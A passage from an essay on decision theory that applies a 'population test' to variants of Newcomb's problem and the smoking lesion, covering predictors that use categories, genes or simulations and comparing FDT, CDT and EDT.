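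MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting someone's choice are like this. For example, a predictor might paint the transparent box the chooser's favorite color, knowing that this will make it hard for her to leave the box behind. He considers this a serious problem for FDT. The intuition that we should one-box is supposed to motivate the theory, and that intuition never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

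A defender of FDT can accept the verdict. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to MacAskill and other critics, proposes that an agent should look for a connection she can exploit between her choices and something else in the world, and follow CDT if she finds none. Her choices have no such connection with her nationality or her genes, so she should take both boxes in these cases. On this view, a Scot who one-boxes overestimates the predictor's insight, and she would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

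This advice is good for Scots only while the predictor keeps its old beliefs about them. Suppose a town has 5,000 Scots, 80% of whom one-box, and 5,000 English people, 20% of whom one-box. A predictor that fills only the Scots' boxes correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. If all the Scots start taking both boxes, they get $1,001,000 each for as long as the predictor keeps filling their boxes. Once it notices the change and stops, later Scots who take both get $1,000 each. To apply the test, we need to know whether the predictor would revise its beliefs, and how soon.

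MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose some physical process, like the lesion, inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, they should presumably take both boxes. Now suppose someone looks at the process, works out from it who will one-box, and fills those people's boxes. A follower of FDT would presumably want to take one box, although the money still depends on the same process. If we gradually made the process more like a person making predictions, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

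The population test doesn't require us to decide when a process becomes a predictor. What matters is Sjölander's Δ, which here is the difference in the share of full boxes between universal one-boxing and universal two-boxing. Universal one-boxing is better by

Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This advantage increases steadily as the process becomes more sensitive to people's policies. The better policy changes at the threshold of 0.001, but the two policies are equally good there, so it matters little which side a case near the threshold falls on. It is difficult, however, to find out what Δ is.

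### A lesion that affects how people decide

The smoking lesion can also become more like Newcomb's problem. In a story by Neal, everyone once believed, mistakenly, that smokers got more cancer but that smoking wasn't the cause. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Later research found that smokers do get more cancer and that smoking isn't the cause. Interviews showed that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires about smoking.

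The lesion must therefore affect which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT, so they smoke, and they also tend to get cancer. The tickle defence does not help here because everyone has the same desire to smoke, so nobody can tell from that desire whether she has the lesion.

Ahmed thinks such a lesion is absurd. He argues that if it makes people smoke, it must also do so among people who have never heard of it. CDT and EDT give these people the same advice, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by inclining them towards one theory. Neal accepts this reasoning for a population in which some people are uninformed, but in his story everyone knows about the correlation and what it means. He also finds Ahmed's position odd, since Ahmed allows that two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma might share an unpredictable process of deliberation. Neither player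 could then know the result until she had decided, even if she knew all her own desires.

Eells reasoned that rational people would all use the correct rule. Neal answers that people who try to be rational still make mistakes about decision theory. He adds that people with the lesion and people without it could each be convinced that their own rule was the rational one. He says that if perfect rationality would make EDT and CDT agree, that version of the problem is uninteresting. These answers show that the story is possible. Neal admits that it is implausible, but he doesn't think the usual smoking lesion is much more plausible.

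Universal abstention is harder to imagine in Neal's story than in the usual one. In the usual story, we can suppose that the lesion still makes people love smoking and that they abstain anyway. In Neal's story, the lesion influences smoking only by influencing people's rules. If everyone follows a rule that tells them to abstain, either fewer people have the lesion or it has lost its influence.

Suppose everyone with the lesion uses a rule that recommends smoking, and everyone without it uses a rule that recommends abstaining. If we keep this link between lesion and rule, nobody has the lesion when everyone abstains, and everybody has it when everyone smokes. If we break the link, 20% of people have the lesion under either policy.

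| | Everyone abstains | Everyone smokes | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the link and change the number of lesions | $990,000 | $11,000 | Abstaining, by $979,000 |
| Keep the lesions and break the link | $794,000 | $795,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |

The same choice arises when the link between the lesion and smoking is weaker. In the earlier population, 90% of people with the lesion smoked, as did 10% of everyone else. At these rates, 1,000 people would still smoke even if nobody had the lesion, so we would have to change the rates to get everyone to abstain.

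Which row of the table applies depends on how everyone came to abstain. A commenter in the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argued that the question is ill defined if the lesion affects people's ability to reason, because they may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may succeed only with some probability. For example, if lessons in abstinence persuade everyone without the lesion but only 60% of those who have it, 800 people still smoke and 2,060 still get cancer. The average payoff is then $794,080, which is $920 less than if everyone smoked.

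We can tell whether abstaining is better even if lessons don't reach everyone. As long as the number of lesions stays the same, every person who gives up smoking loses $1,000 and gains nothing. Abstaining could be better only if the change of policy also made the lesion less common, and nothing in Neal's story suggests how that could happen.

Neal also favors smoking, but he argues from an individual's point of view. Suppose a woman notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than people she considers irrational, perhaps because some gene affects both reasoning and health. It would be strange for her to think she could avoid cancer by doing something she considered irrational.

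Neal uses the same story to reply to Ahmed's defence of one-boxing before a genetic test. Suppose the woman could pay a small fee to find out whether she had the lesion. Under EDT, she would smoke whatever the result. Neal thinks that under EDT she should still pay the fee, which seems clearly irrational to him.

Whether EDT gives this advice depends on what paying is evidence for. If only followers of EDT would pay, and few of them have the lesion, then paying is as good a sign as abstaining that she doesn't have it, and she can also enjoy smoking. But if paying is no evidence about the lesion, she should expect about $795,000, less the fee, from finding out and then smoking. In the earlier mixed population, abstaining without finding out is worth about $963,500 by EDT's formula, so under EDT she should refuse the information even if it is free. That is almost as strange as paying for it.

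### When people don't know what they want

The tickle defence can also fail when a lesion works through desires that people don't recognize. The commentary *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes a gene that causes cancer and also gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so everyone with the gene smokes. The chooser only slightly prefers smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer, so she doesn't have the gene. But she can't tell, because she doesn't know how strong her desires are. Abstaining would be good news for her, so EDT advises it.

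Here the population test depends on whom we count. If we count only people with the chooser's actual preferences, none of them has the gene, and universal smoking is better by $1,000 per person. But she can't tell whether she belongs to this group. If we count everyone who might be in her position, we must include people with the gene, who can't all abstain while the gene has its usual effect. If something prevented them from smoking, they would still get cancer and would also lose something they wanted more than their health. Smoking is the better policy whichever group we count, but only in the first group could everyone follow either policy without changing the story.

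### A predictor that simulates the chooser

The test is clearest when the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the chooser. Neal thinks nothing less would make the predictor right 99.99% of the time. Someone's choice might depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. No set of categories could capture such details, so the predictor would have to measure her brain and body, then simulate her thoughts and the room where she will decide.

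Current technology is nowhere near copying a person, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal thinks it may be possible in principle to simulate someone well enough to produce a very similar person, although some people's choices might still depend on details that the simulation got wrong. A computer program would be much easier to copy, but he sets programs aside because Newcomb's problem is about people.

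If the predictor is 99.99% accurate, people get an average of $999,900 each if everyone one-boxes and $1,100 if everyone two-boxes. It doesn't matter whether the predictor has collected new figures, because it works out each person's choice afresh. It also accounts for changes of mind after it has filled the boxes, as long as the simulation includes their causes. An unexpected visitor who argued for one-boxing could still make the predictions wrong, so Neal requires the room to be isolated.

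As mentioned earlier, Neal argues that CDT also recommends one-boxing in this case if the simulation is conscious, because the chooser can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the expected benefit of taking one box is

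½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This formula doesn't include the simulation's accuracy because, under CDT, only the effects of this one decision count. If the real person and the simulation both one-box, the total benefit doubles to $999,000. The population test gives the same result for a perfect simulation.

The argument assumes that the simulated person cares what happens to the real one and that the simulation is conscious. The population test needs neither assumption. If the simulated person cared only about herself, Neal says, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT would advise taking both boxes. He finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost the same as the real person's and who can't be sure she isn't that person. If the simulation isn't conscious, the chooser knows she is real, and Neal would advise her to take both boxes, as with a category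 predictor, even though universal one-boxing would still fill nearly every box.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a simulation of the chooser as a plain case of subjunctive dependence, but MacAskill doubts there is any fact about whether the simulation runs the same algorithm as the chooser. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. We could say that it computes different sums, or that it computes the same sums and writes the answers differently. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* answers that the two calculators are equivalent because we can relabel one's answers to get the other's, and that an agent needs no more than this equivalence. We can apply the population test without settling the question, since we only have to count the full boxes under each policy.

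Even when the predictor uses a simulation, the answer can change if people have more than two policies to choose from. The same essay considers an agent who can detect whether she is in a simulation. Her best policy is to take one box if she is and both if she isn't. If everyone in a town followed this policy, the predictor would fill every box, everyone would leave with $1,001,000, and the predictor would be wrong about all of them.

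Neal describes a much smaller advantage for people who can randomize. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by what most of them do. If each person, real or simulated, one-boxes with probability *p*, at least two of the three simulations one-box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The real person's expected payoff is then *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, where it exceeds $1,000,000 by eight cents. A single simulation that two-boxes doesn't change the prediction, so a small chance of two-boxing costs almost nothing and sometimes earns the real person an extra $1,000.

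### What we would need to know

The table gives the better policy under different assumptions about each case. The figures for the gene are for followers of UDT in the example above, and the others are averages for the whole population.

| Case | If the hidden state responds to the policy | If it doesn't respond | What we need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor uses categories | One-boxing, by $999,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Whether it collects new figures after people change policy |
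| Predictor reads one gene | One-boxing, by $999,000, if their policy would lead it to read their gene | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | How it chooses which gene to read |
| Predictor uses nationality | One-boxing, by $999,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Whether it would revise its beliefs about each nationality |
| Lesion affects the decision rule | Abstaining, by $979,000, if the link is perfect | Smoking, by $1,000 | Whether a change of rule would come with fewer lesions, or people with the lesion could adopt a new rule |
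| Predictor simulates the chooser | One-boxing, by $998,800 | Two-boxing, by $1,000, if something outside the simulation changes people's choices | Whether the simulation includes everything that affects the choice, and whether people can tell that they are in it |
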